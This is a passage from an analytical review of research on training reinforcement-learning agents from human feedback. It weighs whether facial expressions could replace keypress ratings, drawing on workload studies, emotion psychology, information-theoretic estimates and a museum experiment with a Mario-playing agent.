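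Afterwards, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index on a five-point scale. The average was 1.91 for stars and 2.06 for pairs (p = 0.7), but with about 15 people in each group, the experiment would usually have missed a difference smaller than roughly two thirds of a point. Both averages are low, which suggests that neither method was much of a burden. However, an experimenter sat next to the participants during the training, and Hindemith and colleagues suspect that people didn't want to admit that the task was demanding.

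The choice of method affected the robots' learning much more than it seemed to affect the trainers. Robots whose trainers compared pairs of attempts first caught the ball after 19 attempts on average, against 36 for robots rated with stars (p < 0.01). The two groups' robots used different learning algorithms. To test whether this alone explained the difference, Hindemith and colleagues replaced the trainers with cameras that measured how close the ball came to the cup. The advantage of pairs disappeared, and the algorithm for stars achieved a higher share of catches, 25 per cent against 19. People apparently gave better feedback when they compared attempts, with no measurable increase in their workload.

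Interviews with the trainers suggest a reason. Several people who gave stars said that at first they gave five for a near miss, but once the robot had succeeded, they gave five only for a catch. None of those who compared pairs reported changing their strategy. These accounts support Knox and colleagues' conjecture that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. A trainer who gives stars therefore has to keep track of her own scale as well as the robot.

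In a much larger survey, *User Perception of Teachable Robots*, Tarakli and Di Nuovo (2023) asked 138 people about similar methods. Each respondent watched an experimenter rate a small robot with a joystick, watched an experimenter choose between videos of it, or watched the robot download a finished program without any teaching. The respondents, who did no teaching themselves, rated the two teaching methods about equally easy to use.

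They also tended to rate both methods as easier to use than the download, although these differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is odd if ease of use reflects effort, because the download required none. Tarakli and Di Nuovo suggest that people find a method easy when it resembles ordinary human teaching. Such ratings can't replace a measurement of workload, especially when they come from people who only watched someone else do the work.

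### Frustration with agents that don't listen

Two studies at the Georgia Institute of Technology asked trainers about their frustration. In the first, *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019), 24 people each trained two agents by talking to them live. The agents had to rescue an injured person in a simple video game. People praised or criticised one agent's actions in their own words, and told the other agent to go up, down, left or right.

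People found the agent that learned from praise and criticism more frustrating than the one that learned from instructions (p = 0.0046). They also spent longer training it, although they gave it about as many comments as they gave the other agent instructions (p = 0.26 for the difference). A comment may take more thought than an instruction, and a longer session means more watching, so the similar counts don't support Krening and Feigh's conclusion that the two methods took equal effort.

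The frustration may also have come from the agent's reaction rather than from judging itself. An agent told "right" went right at once and kept going for a while, whereas an agent told "that's a bad idea" only adjusted its estimate of which action was best, so the trainer might see no change. People also rated the second agent as slower to respond and less intelligent. To separate the effect of the feedback's form from that of the agent's reaction, the researchers would have needed agents that responded equally visibly to both kinds of feedback.

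Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, came closer to this by keeping the form of input fixed. Trainers used arrow keys to guide agents through a maze they could only partly see. A first group of 24 people trained in a maze without hazards, and a second group of 30 trained in one with water that ended the attempt. Everyone trained four agents:

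- one that followed each instruction for one step;
- one that followed it for five steps;
- one that waited two seconds before following it;
- one that followed it only 60 per cent of the time.

Frustration differed strongly between the agents in both mazes (p < 0.0001), although the trainers used the same keys for all of them. The agent that often ignored instructions was the most frustrating. When people explained what had frustrated them, 67 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second mentioned whether the agent obeyed. Effort came up in only 24 and 7 per cent of the answers. This comparison somewhat understates the role of effort, since people were explaining differences between agents they had trained with the same keys. The answers still suggest that replacing the keys with a camera would leave much of the frustration in place, and an agent that misread its trainer's face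 would probably add to it.

The result for the agent with the two-second delay is more relevant to workload. Trainers disliked this agent in an earlier experiment, where they could see the whole maze. In the partly hidden maze with water, it was the least frustrating of the four. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that people welcomed the time to decide. If so, part of the strain of live teaching comes from having to decide quickly, and slowing the agent down is one remedy that doesn't require a camera.

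In the maze without hazards, people gave less advice to the agents they trained later in the session. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to fatigue or disengagement, but they measured neither. However, people kept advising the agent that often ignored instructions, even when they trained it late in the session. As with the misbehaving Tetris agents, trainers who had been giving less advice could apparently still respond when they had a reason to. They may have given less because they had learned how little advice an obedient agent needs.

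### Recent measurements and preference labelling

*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) used the NASA index to compare two other activities. People reported a lower workload when they passively watched an agent play a game than when they played it themselves as a demonstration. The researchers meant to use brain signals recorded during the watching as feedback, so the result supports their case against demonstration. Someone who presses approval keys is neither passively watching nor playing, so the result doesn't settle whether brain signals would be less work than a keyboard. Pressing the keys is presumably at least as much work as only watching, but the comparison doesn't show how much more.

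In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people wrote the reward themselves by adjusting the weights of a formula. Some of them also saw a score for how well the formula agreed with their preferences. These people reported a lower workload than those without the score (t = −2.64, p = 0.02), and their agents landed successfully 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for those without it.

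People who saw the score on the screen reported a lower load, even though they had one more thing to read. The score may have saved them from guessing. But they also felt more successful, which lowers the index even if the work is no easier.

Fatigue could also affect the people whose judgements train language models. In preference labelling, they repeatedly read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The closest task in these experiments is choosing between two captions. People did not rate this as significantly more effortful than giving one caption a thumbs up or down, but they found it more needlessly complex and were less confident in their answers. Results from one-word captions are a poor guide to comparing long answers, which people have to read and remember first.

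When asked about mistakes, some of the robot trainers who compared pairs said that the two movements had been too similar, and others said that they had been unsure or found the difference hard to judge. If the same holds for text, labelling should become harder as a model improves and both of its answers are good. Labellers also can't control when the next question comes. Bignold and colleagues describe earlier research by Cakmak and Thomaz in which a stream of questions from an agent bored and frustrated people, some of whom said that they began to "turn their brain off". These self-reports are at least as consistent with boredom as with overload.

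### How much of the first premise has a measurement behind it

The first premise was that explicit rating burdens the trainer enough to matter. The most direct measurement, by Koppol and colleagues, counts mildly against this premise, because giving a finished video a thumbs up or down was one of the less demanding ways to teach. Hindemith and colleagues also found low workload scores for rating a robot that waited for its trainer.

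The experiments with live agents measured frustration, the number of responses and their accuracy. None measured how much rating a live agent with keys adds to a trainer's workload, compared with only watching it, or whether that added workload grows over a long session. The size of the added workload matters more for the proposal to use a camera, because it is the most a camera could remove.

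## What an expression must tell an agent to stand in for a keypress

A keypress gives the program four pieces of information: that the trainer has made a judgement, whether it is favourable or unfavourable, that it concerns something that happened a moment ago, and that it concerns the agent, since the keys have no other use. A camera can replace the keyboard only if the program can recover all four from the trainer's face.

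Any of them can be missing. The table shows what would happen if a program counted every smile as +1 and every frown or wince as −1.

| What the trainer does | What the program gets wrong | What it then does |
|---|---|---|
| Frowns in concentration while she works out whether a move is good | Whether she has made a judgement | Punishes a move she may be about to approve |
| Smiles in frustration when the agent repeats a mistake | The sign | Rewards the mistake |
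| Winces because she sees a mistake coming | The time | Punishes whatever came before the mistake |
| Smiles at a friend who has just walked in | The target | Rewards whatever the agent has just done |

The harm an early wince does depends on how the program assigns credit. Knox and Stone's rule applies feedback to actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. If a trainer in Mountain Car winces 0.3 seconds before a wrong move, the rule applies the punishment to actions taken 0.5 to 0.9 seconds before that move. At 150 milliseconds per action, the punishment falls on the fourth, fifth and sixth actions before the mistake instead of on the mistake itself.

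Sometimes that would be right, because the earlier actions may have caused the mistake. To allow for the other cases, the program could also spread the credit over later actions, but then each action would get a smaller share and more of the credit would go to the wrong actions.

### How well faces show feelings

Psychologists have mostly studied whether faces reveal emotions, whereas an agent needs only a judgement of its behaviour. But if faces show even strong feelings unreliably, they probably won't show a mild opinion about a Tetris piece any more reliably.

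Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They separate two probabilities that are easy to confuse. One is the probability that a happy person smiles. The other is the probability that a smiling person is happy, which also depends on how often people smile when they are not happy. A program that sees a smile needs the second kind. For a trainer, Bayes' rule gives it as

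$$P(\text{approves}\mid\text{smile})=\frac{P(\text{smile}\mid\text{approves})\,P(\text{approves})}{P(\text{smile})}$$

The evidence on the first kind of probability is discouraging. Barrett and colleagues cite a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22 per cent of emotional episodes, and the averages for single emotions ranged from 11 to 35 per cent. The intensity of the face correlated at 0.31 with measures of the emotion, which means one accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in the other. This is better than chance, but Barrett and colleagues class it as weak.

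The second kind of probability is mostly unknown, because few studies report how often people make a face without feeling the emotion it supposedly expresses. Suppose a trainer smiles at 22 per cent of the moves she approves of and 11 per cent of those she disapproves of. If good and bad moves are equally common, a smile means approval two times out of three, since 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.11) ≈ 0.67. She also watches more than 80 per cent of the moves without smiling.

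People are poor judges of their own facial expressions. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli, 2023) describes an experiment in which people entered a laboratory through a bare corridor. While they were inside, the researchers moved the corridor's walls to make a small bright green room with a red chair, which the participants found when they left. Almost everyone reported being surprised and showing it, but only 5 per cent made the standard surprised face. A trainer who says that anyone could read her opinion of the agent from her face may well be wrong.

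When researchers ask people to show how they express an emotion, the posed faces match the expected patterns more closely than spontaneous reactions do. Barrett and colleagues suggest that people may be posing a stereotype. If so, a program that learned from posed faces would rely on expressions that trainers seldom make without being asked.

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 emotions. The actors used the stereotypical expressions with moderate reliability and specificity only for fear, happiness and surprise. Happiness could serve as approval, but that list leaves out anger and sadness, the obvious candidates for disapproval.

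Software also makes mistakes. In a 2017 competition that Barrett and colleagues describe, 38 programs trained on a million images had to detect individual facial movements in pictures from everyday life, and their accuracy stayed below 83 per cent. Newer programs are presumably better, but even a program that detects every smile still has to infer what each one means.

### Faces made for other people

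Patterson and colleagues doubt that faces express emotions. Fridlund developed an alternative in the 1990s, the behavioural ecology view, which treats facial movements as tools for influencing other people. On this view, people smile to invite someone to play or be friends, pout to ask for help or comfort, and scowl to push someone to give way, whether or not they are happy, sad or angry at the time.

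Two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match fit this view. The researchers looked for the Duchenne smile, which also raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and which many people take as a sign of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues report that only 8 of 55 winners produced one in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second. All 8 in the first study were interacting with someone when they smiled. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the winners' reported happiness did.

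An audience also affects people's expressions when their judgement stays the same. *An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback* reports that people smelling pleasant and unpleasant odours made easily recognisable faces when they knew someone was watching. They made fewer when a hidden camera filmed them alone, although they rated the strong odours similarly in both situations. A lack of expression is therefore poor evidence that a trainer has no opinion.

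A trainer who works alone may therefore show little expression, and one who works around other people may show a lot but direct it at them. But people also treat things as an audience. Patterson and colleagues mention houseplants and uncooperative computers, so a trainer may scowl at an agent too. How often she does so may depend on whether the agent seems to her like something that could respond.

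In one respect, the behavioural ecology view supports reading verdicts from faces. Patterson and colleagues argue that many expressions are comments on something outside the person. If you ask a friend how a film was and she grimaces, the grimace is about the film. An agent needs this kind of comment rather than information about how the trainer feels.

*Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes appraisal theories, which have a similar implication. They hold that people evaluate an event in several respects, such as whether it helps or hinders their goals, and that these evaluations directly produce particular elements of an expression. A program might then be able to detect that the trainer thinks things are going badly without first deciding whether the trainer is angry or sad.

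Children use faces as feedback. In an example from *How do Faces Influence Behavior?*, a child takes a caregiver's smile as a sign that something is safe to approach and a frown as a warning to back off. But the child can usually see what the caregiver is looking at and knows a good deal about the situation. A program that receives only a cropped video of the trainer's face lacks both kinds of information.

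Defenders of the older basic-emotion approach hold that each emotion has a typical face and that actual expressions vary around it. They do not claim that every angry person scowls. Dacher Keltner, a Berkeley psychologist, co-wrote a defense of the approach in reply to a newspaper article by Barrett, but Barrett and colleagues quote him as denying any "one-to-one correspondence" between facial movements and emotions. Supporters usually attribute the exceptions to outside influences, such as social rules about which feelings to show or a person's efforts to control them.

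Later work gives the defenders some support. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional experiences. Faces evidently carry more information than a count of stereotyped smiles and scowls captures. However, a pattern that holds across thousands of videos can still be a poor guide to a single reaction. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) confirm in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* that the dispute continues.

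The dispute matters less for training an agent than it might seem. If a trainer smiles at a mistake, the program rewards the mistake, whether she is politely hiding annoyance or the smile has nothing to do with her feelings.

A trainer's verdict on an agent is easier to check than an emotion. Psychologists have no objective measure of an emotion and mostly rely on what people say they feel, but a trainer can record her verdict by pressing a key while a camera films her face. A program can then predict the key from her face, and the share of correct predictions shows how much her face reveals about her verdict.

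### What one reading is worth

Li and colleagues did this in their museum experiment, with accuracies including 66 and 78 per cent. The difference between these accuracies and that of a keypress is larger than it may seem.

Information theory measures it in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Suppose that good and bad moves are equally common and that a reading of the face is correct with probability *p*, whichever kind of move it was. The reading then carries

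$$I(p)=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. A coin toss (*p* = 0.5) carries nothing, and an error-free keypress (*p* = 1) carries 1 bit. For the two accuracies, the formula gives

$$I(0.66)=1-0.396-0.529\approx 0.075$$
$$I(0.78)=1-0.280-0.481\approx 0.24$$

The extra 12 percentage points of accuracy more than triple the information, but even the better reading carries only about a quarter as much as a perfect keypress. Real trainers sometimes press the wrong key or press too late, but a keypress that is right nine times out of ten still carries 0.53 bit, more than twice as much as the better reading.

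These figures overstate how well facial expressions can replace keypresses, because they cover only whether a judgement was positive or negative. Li and colleagues predicted trainers' feedback from their expressions around the time they pressed a key, so the keypress had already established that the trainer had made a judgement, roughly when, and that it was about the agent. Without keypresses, a program would have to infer all of this from the video.

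The trainer smiles at 22 per cent of good moves and 11 per cent of bad ones, so her smiles correctly indicate a good move two times out of three, about as often as the weaker reading is right. But because she smiles so rarely, her face provides only about 0.016 bit per move, roughly a fifth of the 0.075 bit from that reading.

Bad moves also become rarer as the agent improves. Suppose it now makes 900 good moves out of 1,000, and the program reads the trainer's verdict correctly 66 per cent of the time. The program detects 66 of the 100 bad moves but also reports disapproval for 306 good ones, so more than four out of five reports of disapproval are false. People tend to press fewer keys at this stage of training, which is when a camera is supposed to help.

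### Adding up many weak readings

A camera does have one advantage, which is that it can collect far more reactions than a tired trainer will give keypresses. Many weak readings can add up to a strong one. Suppose the program reads the trainer's face on *n* occasions when she is judging the same move, where *n* is odd, and goes with the majority. If the errors are independent, so that one wrong reading makes the next no more likely to be wrong, the majority is right with probability

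$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each of seven readings has a 78 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right when at least four are. The probabilities of exactly four, five, six and seven correct readings are 0.138, 0.293, 0.347 and 0.176, which add up to 0.954.

| Number of readings | Majority correct, each reading 66% accurate | Majority correct, each reading 78% accurate |
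|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 73.2% | 87.6% |
| 7 | 81.6% | 95.4% |
| 15 | 90.2% | 99.2% |
| 25 | 95.2% | 99.9% |

The program therefore needs 7 readings in the better case to be right at least 95 per cent of the time, since 5 give only 92.6 per cent. In the weaker case it needs 25, since 23 give 94.4 per cent.

Twenty-five pictures of the same smile count for little more than one reading, because if the first misleads the program, the others almost certainly will too. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes those pictures in less than a second, but to get 25 separate readings, the program has to wait until the trainer has reacted to the same kind of move 25 times.

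Even separate reactions from the same person are not independent. Barrett and colleagues warn that someone who scowls a lot during an experiment will seem to scowl reliably in anger, when she actually scowls at everything. A trainer with this habit will look as if she disapproves of the agent day after day. Another trainer may smile whenever she is frustrated, and collecting more of her reactions would only repeat the error of reading her smiles as approval.

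For example, suppose a program reads four out of five trainers correctly 90 per cent of the time, but reads the fifth correctly only 30 per cent of the time, because she smiles at mistakes. Its average accuracy is 78 per cent, the same as in the right-hand column of the table. Taking the majority of seven readings of each trainer raises the average to only 82 per cent, and taking the majority of 25 lowers it to 80. More readings make the program less accurate for the fifth trainer, as the majority is right 13 per cent of the time with seven readings and 2 per cent with 25.

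A TAMER agent's many small corrections have much the same effect as counting votes, because they move each prediction towards the average of the labels. If readings are right 66 per cent of the time and the errors are random, the average label approaches 0.66 − 0.34 = +0.32 for a good move and −0.32 for a bad one. Both values are closer to zero than they should be, but the good move still ranks higher, so the agent chooses it.

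Errors that depend on the move can reverse that ranking. A trainer is most likely to frown in concentration when a placement is hard to judge, and some of those placements will be good. If she frowns at the good ones more often than she smiles, their average label is negative, so the agent learns to avoid them, and further frowns reinforce the error.

Having many cues can therefore make up for their low accuracy only if the errors are not systematic. The program can't tell whether they are from the video alone, since a trainer who smiles at mistakes looks much like one whose agent is doing well. To tell the two apart, it has to compare the trainer's face with something whose meaning is already known, such as her keypresses or, for a learned reaction mapping, the rewards in a practice task.

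## An experiment that asked trainers to use their faces

Li and colleagues ran the first large study of TAMER at NEMO, a science museum in Amsterdam. There, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained agents to play a version of Super Mario Bros. while cameras filmed their faces. The researchers told about half of the visitors that the agent would learn from their expressions as well as their keypresses. But every agent learned only from keypresses, because the researchers thought it too difficult to read faces accurately in real time outside a laboratory.

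The recordings let the researchers study afterwards whether the extra instruction burdened the trainers and whether a program could tell from a trainer's face which key she had pressed.

### Training Mario in a museum

In the game, Infinite Mario, the agent steers a small figure past pits, walls and monsters. At each step it picks one of 12 combinations of moving, jumping and sprinting. It gets 100 points for finishing a level, 1 for each coin or monster, −10 for dying and −0.01 for every time step, so most of a good score comes from running to the right without dying. When the study's first author trained the agent on the easiest level, it reached 120 points after 12 attempts, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 500. A capable trainer could therefore produce a decent player in a short session.

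Visitors took part in groups of up to four, usually families or friends. They trained separate agents in the same room, each at a table facing away from the others. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes, and anyone could stop early. The researchers created four conditions by varying whether trainers were told to use facial expressions and whether there was a leaderboard.

| Condition | Told to use their faces | Saw a leaderboard | Trainers analysed |
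|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | 109 |
| Instruction only | Yes | No | 100 |
| Leaderboard only | No | Yes | 135 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 154 |

Trainers given the instruction were supposed to look happy when they pressed the approval key and sad when they pressed the disapproval key. Everyone saw a bar chart of their own agent's scores. The leaderboard also showed the first name, latest score and rank of everyone in the group, so a child could see whether she had overtaken her father. Li and colleagues included it because Li's earlier paper with Whiteson and others, *Social Interaction for Efficient Agent Learning from Human Reward*, had found that competition led trainers to give more feedback and produce better agents.

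The table covers 498 people, after the researchers excluded 63. Ten had problems such as a missing parental consent form or no experience of the game. The other 53 had misunderstood the instructions, got stuck and alternated the two keys at random, or interrupted their relatives. Excluding them was reasonable, but if some pressed keys at random because the extra instruction overwhelmed them, excluding them also removed some of the evidence of workload.

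### Whether making faces added to the load

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2016) first published a reason for the instruction in a two-page abstract, *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*. They write that they mainly wanted to examine how an additional channel affects trainers' cognitive load and whether this depends on age or gender. In their 2020 article, Li and colleagues instead say they wanted to examine the effect on the agent's learning and the relationship between feedback and expressions. They still predicted that making faces would distract trainers from giving good keypress feedback, and that the trainers' agents would play worse.

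Neither text reports a measurement of workload. Visitors could have rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale in a few seconds when the researchers asked them for comments after the session. A University of Amsterdam thesis on TAMER, *Socially intelligent autonomous agents that learn from human reward* (2016), claims to help "ease the human teacher's cognitive load". The museum experiment can't support such a claim, because everyone in it trained with the full keyboard task.

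The researchers gave trainers no practice session because they worried that trainers would tire of posing facial expressions. This worry is odd, because the study proposes facial expressions as a less tiring alternative to rating by hand.

The number of keypresses is an indirect sign of workload. Trainers pressed keys about as often with the instruction to use their faces as without it, whether or not they had a leaderboard. In all four conditions, they pressed more at first and much less later. This is only mildly reassuring about the load of the extra task, because the count doesn't show how hard trainers were working or how many presses were correct.

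The keypress count also suggests that trainers followed the instruction loosely. The recordings contain about 207,000 keypresses, or more than 400 per trainer, which is roughly one every two seconds over a full session. At that rate, most trainers probably matched their expressions to their presses only now and then, so the experiment provides little evidence about the workload of using the face as consistently as the keys.

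The agents' performance is another indirect sign. Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015), in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, report that, as predicted, agents did somewhat worse when their trainers had been told to use their faces. But the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21 without the leaderboard and 0.28 with it), and the instruction accounted for less than half a per cent of the variation in performance (correlations of 0.06 and 0.04).

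### The result for girls under 13

Li and colleagues' 2016 abstract also reports, however, that the instruction had a significantly negative effect on the agents of female trainers, especially girls under 13 (p = 0.008) and those who did not manage to train their agents well (p = 0.01). This is the clearest sign in the experiment that posing can interfere with training. A child who is thinking about her expression may well miss some of Mario's actions.

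There are good reasons not to rely on this result, though. The abstract gives neither the size of the effect nor the number of girls. The visitors included 352 children and 221 females, so if the proportion of females was the same among children as among all visitors, there were about 139 girls. That is about 35 per condition before exclusions, a small sample for a task in which completing one level changes the score by 100 points.

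It also matters how many subgroups the researchers looked at, and they don't say. Two sexes, two age groups and three levels of agent performance would make 12. If the instruction had no effect on anyone, the smallest of 12 independent p-values would still be 0.008 or lower about 9 per cent of the time:

$$1-(1-0.008)^{12}\approx 0.09$$

A common safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. The result for young girls would pass with six comparisons (a threshold of 0.0083) but not with seven (0.0071).

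The result for trainers with poor agents has a further problem. If the instruction changes how well an agent performs, it can also change whether its trainer is in that group, and the trainers compared are then no longer random samples of those who did and didn't get the instruction.

Analyses of this experiment also differ on whether the leaderboard helped the agents. In the 2015 abstract, its benefit is far from significant (p = 0.30 without the instruction and 0.21 with it). In the 2016 abstract, an analysis that considers several factors together gives p = 0.035. The second analysis may be more sensitive. But members of a family trained in the same room and competed with one another, so their results were probably related, and a test that treats them as unrelated gives p-values that are too small.

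The result is more credible because the researchers had predicted that the instruction would do harm and had planned to look at age and gender. However, the 2020 article neither repeats nor withdraws the result. It shows how many males and females of each age took part but does not report a difference between them. The result is a reason to run another experiment with children, which would need to measure load because girls could have done worse for other reasons. For instance, they may have felt self-conscious about pulling faces near their relatives or have had less practice at the game.

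### Posed and spontaneous expressions

A posed expression is one that a person makes on purpose, unlike a spontaneous one. Psychologists classify expressions as posed or spontaneous by how they obtained them. Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020), in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, count an expression as posed if the person moved certain muscles on request, acted out a scene or recalled a real experience to show the emotion. An actor who thinks of a bereavement may really feel sad, but she is still posing because she means to show it. To get spontaneous expressions, researchers record people during activities such as watching a film or playing a video game.

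Posed and spontaneous expressions differ in how long they last, how intense they are and how symmetrical they look, and they seem to use different nerve pathways. But the two often mix, as *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* points out. For example, a museum visitor told to look happy might have enjoyed a good jump and then made her smile bigger for the camera.

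Posed expressions are easier to recognise than spontaneous ones. Krumhuber and colleagues showed 124 people short videos from 14 collections and ran the same videos through a commercial program. Both the people and the program identified the expression correctly about 65 per cent of the time, and both did better on posed expressions. People also rated the posed ones as more intense, at 4.5 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale, and the more intense an expression seemed, the more often they identified it correctly.

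This advantage requires effort from the trainer. In the museum, trainers had to make the matching face as well as press the right key, so posing was a second explicit task. Posing without the keyboard might be no harder than pressing keys, but the experiment didn't test that, and trainers would still have to pose deliberately for each judgement.

### How competition changed trainers' faces

Li and colleagues measured how expressive the trainers were by tracking 512 points on each face and calculating how much each moved from one second before a keypress to one second after it. The instruction made the mouth move more. Among trainers with a leaderboard, it also increased movement in the upper cheeks and forehead. Li and colleagues conclude that people exaggerated their expressions when they thought the agent was watching.

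The leaderboard had a broader effect, increasing movement across almost the whole face, even though the researchers had not asked people in the leaderboard-only condition to use their faces. Compared directly with the instruction, the leaderboard produced significantly more movement only around the eyebrows, so its advantage is uncertain. Li and colleagues also chose the two-second interval partly because the differences between conditions were largest there, which may have somewhat exaggerated those differences.

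Competition could have made trainers care more about how the agent was doing, but it could also have given them something else to react to. A trainer who grins because she has just passed her brother on the leaderboard is being expressive, but she isn't reacting to Mario's last jump.

### Predicting the key from the face

Li and colleagues used a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to test whether the extra movement indicated approval or disapproval. They cut a two-second clip around every keypress and aligned the images so that the eyes, mouth and other features were always in the same place. Within the classifier, a convolutional neural network picked out visual patterns in each image, and a recurrent neural network tracked how these patterns changed over the clip. The classifier then predicted whether the trainer had pressed the key for approval or disapproval.

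The researchers divided the trainers into five sets, trained the program on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every set had been the test set. In each round, no trainer appeared in both the training and test data, so the program had to rely on patterns that people share. This is a demanding test, and it fits the intended use, since the program would have no recordings of a first-time user to learn from.

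| Condition | Approvals recognised | Disapprovals recognised | All keypresses | Always guessing the commoner key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62% | 69% | 66% | about 50% |
| Instruction only | 65% | 73% | 70% | about 58% |
| Leaderboard only | 75% | 70% | 73% | about 52% |
| Both | 79% | 75% | 78% | about 58% |

Li and colleagues found that the program did significantly better in every condition than random guesses, which were right about half the time. The last column gives a stricter comparison, derived from the mix of keys in their random guesses. A program that ignored the video could have scored 58 per cent in two of the conditions.

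The overall accuracies are not quite comparable because the mix of keys differed. The average of the first two columns doesn't depend on the mix. It is 65.5, 69, 72.5 and 77 per cent, so the order of the conditions stays the same. On this measure, telling people to make faces added about 4 points, and the leaderboard, which put them in a situation they cared about, added 7 or 8.

The 73 per cent in the leaderboard-only condition is the most encouraging figure in the study for anyone who hopes to use implicit cues, because those trainers were not told to express anything. But it isn't clear how much the program learned from their faces that it could not have learned from the game. When Mario dies, the trainer's score stops rising and she may drop a place on the leaderboard, so she winces and presses the disapproval key. The wince then predicts the key press, but the game already records Mario's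 death. A comparison with a program trained only on game data would have shown how much the camera adds.

Many of the two-second clips must also have overlapped, because trainers pressed a key every two seconds on average, and more often early on. If a trainer smiled through a good run and approved of everything in it, the program could get ten keypresses right by recognising one long smile. The smile would indicate that the run was going well, but wouldn't help the program tell the best of the ten actions from the worst.

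### Why the most natural faces were the hardest to read

The program was least accurate, at 66 per cent, for trainers who had neither the instruction nor the leaderboard. Their faces were probably the closest to those of someone training an agent at home. Li and colleagues take the low accuracy as a sign of how hard it is to interpret social cues when people may be smiling for reasons unrelated to the agent. Such smiles can't fully explain the difference between conditions, though, because trainers competing with their relatives had at least as many other reasons to smile.

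Another likely reason is that these trainers showed less expression. Programs often have trouble with small expressions that people can read. Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, describe an earlier test in which software recognised 89 per cent of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21 per cent of subtle ones, while human observers recognised 88 and 79 per cent. So the trainers' faces may have shown some information that the program missed, in which case newer software could do better.

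Dupré and colleagues tested eight commercial programs on 937 videos. The programs identified the emotion in 48 to 62 per cent of the videos and did worse on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones. The researchers point out that developers generally train such programs on posed faces, which are intense and much alike. However, some of the apparent errors may come from the labels, because the creators of the collection of spontaneous expressions assigned the emotions by their own judgement and nobody checked them.

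That explanation doesn't directly apply to the museum, where Li and colleagues trained their program on the visitors' own faces, including the spontaneous ones. But spontaneous expressions vary more from person to person, which causes a similar problem. The instruction had everyone look happy for good and sad for bad, so a program can interpret those expressions even in someone it has never seen. Without the instruction, one trainer may press her lips together when she disapproves while another laughs. A program that first used a trainer's keypresses to learn her habits might do much better.

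Li and colleagues cite Knox for the idea that an agent could use smiles and other reactions that people give without meaning to teach, "without adding any cognitive load to the human". In their own experiment, this describes the trainers who were not told to use facial expressions. Accuracy was highest among trainers who had the extra task of using them. The instruction raised accuracy by about 4 points, but nobody measured how much it added to the trainers' workload.

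### Replaying the sessions with predicted feedback

Li and colleagues also tested whether their predictions were good enough to train an agent. They did not bring the visitors back. They took the recording of each session, with every situation and action, and trained a new agent on it four times, changing only the feedback:

- *Original keypresses* kept their weights, so an action's label depended on how many presses it received and what share of each press TAMER's timing rule assigned to it.
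- *Binary keypresses* kept only the sign, so every label was either positive or negative.
- *Predicted feedback* used the sign that the program had read from the trainer's face at that moment.
- *Random feedback* was positive or negative with equal probability.

Binary keypresses served as the baseline for a classifier that makes no mistakes, and random feedback as the baseline for a useless one. After every 200 time steps, the researchers froze the agent's policy and tested it on 20 games.

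In three conditions, agents trained on predicted feedback did only a little better than agents trained on random feedback. In the condition with both the instruction and the leaderboard, they scored around 10, while agents trained on binary keypresses scored around 20. Li and colleagues describe these scores as close and conclude that an agent can learn from facial expressions alone, but they give no statistical test of the difference.

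Both scores are low. Mario scores about −10 if he dies at once and about 90 if he finishes a level and then dies. Leaving aside coins, monsters and time, an average of 10 means he finished a level in about 20 per cent of games, and an average of 20 means about 30 per cent. The first author's agent, which had a more skilled trainer and played only the easiest level, was scoring 120 after a dozen attempts.

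It is also surprising that 73 per cent accuracy was almost useless and 78 per cent was nearly as good as perfect. If errors are random, the average label for a good action rises only from 0.46 to 0.56 between those two accuracies. Each condition had its own trainers and recordings, so differences between the recordings may explain part of the jump. The researchers could have checked this by randomly reversing 22, 27 or 34 per cent of the keypresses in the same set of recordings.

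Agents trained on the original keypresses had one clear advantage, in that they recovered after their scores fell. With all kinds of feedback, scores rose quickly and then fell. Li and colleagues watched the sessions and attribute the fall to trainers who had taught Mario to run to the right and then moved on to harder things, such as picking up mushrooms. Mushrooms earn no points, and Mario sometimes has to stop or turn back to fetch one. Agents with weighted feedback later recovered by learning to run right again, but agents with binary feedback did not.

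Suppose a trainer is delighted with a jump and presses the approval key three times, and the timing rule assigns 2.4 of these presses to the jump and 0.6 to the steps just before it. With weighted feedback, the agent learns that the jump was much better than those steps. With binary feedback, both count as +1, so the agent learns that they were equally good, even though the trainer meant to reward the jump.

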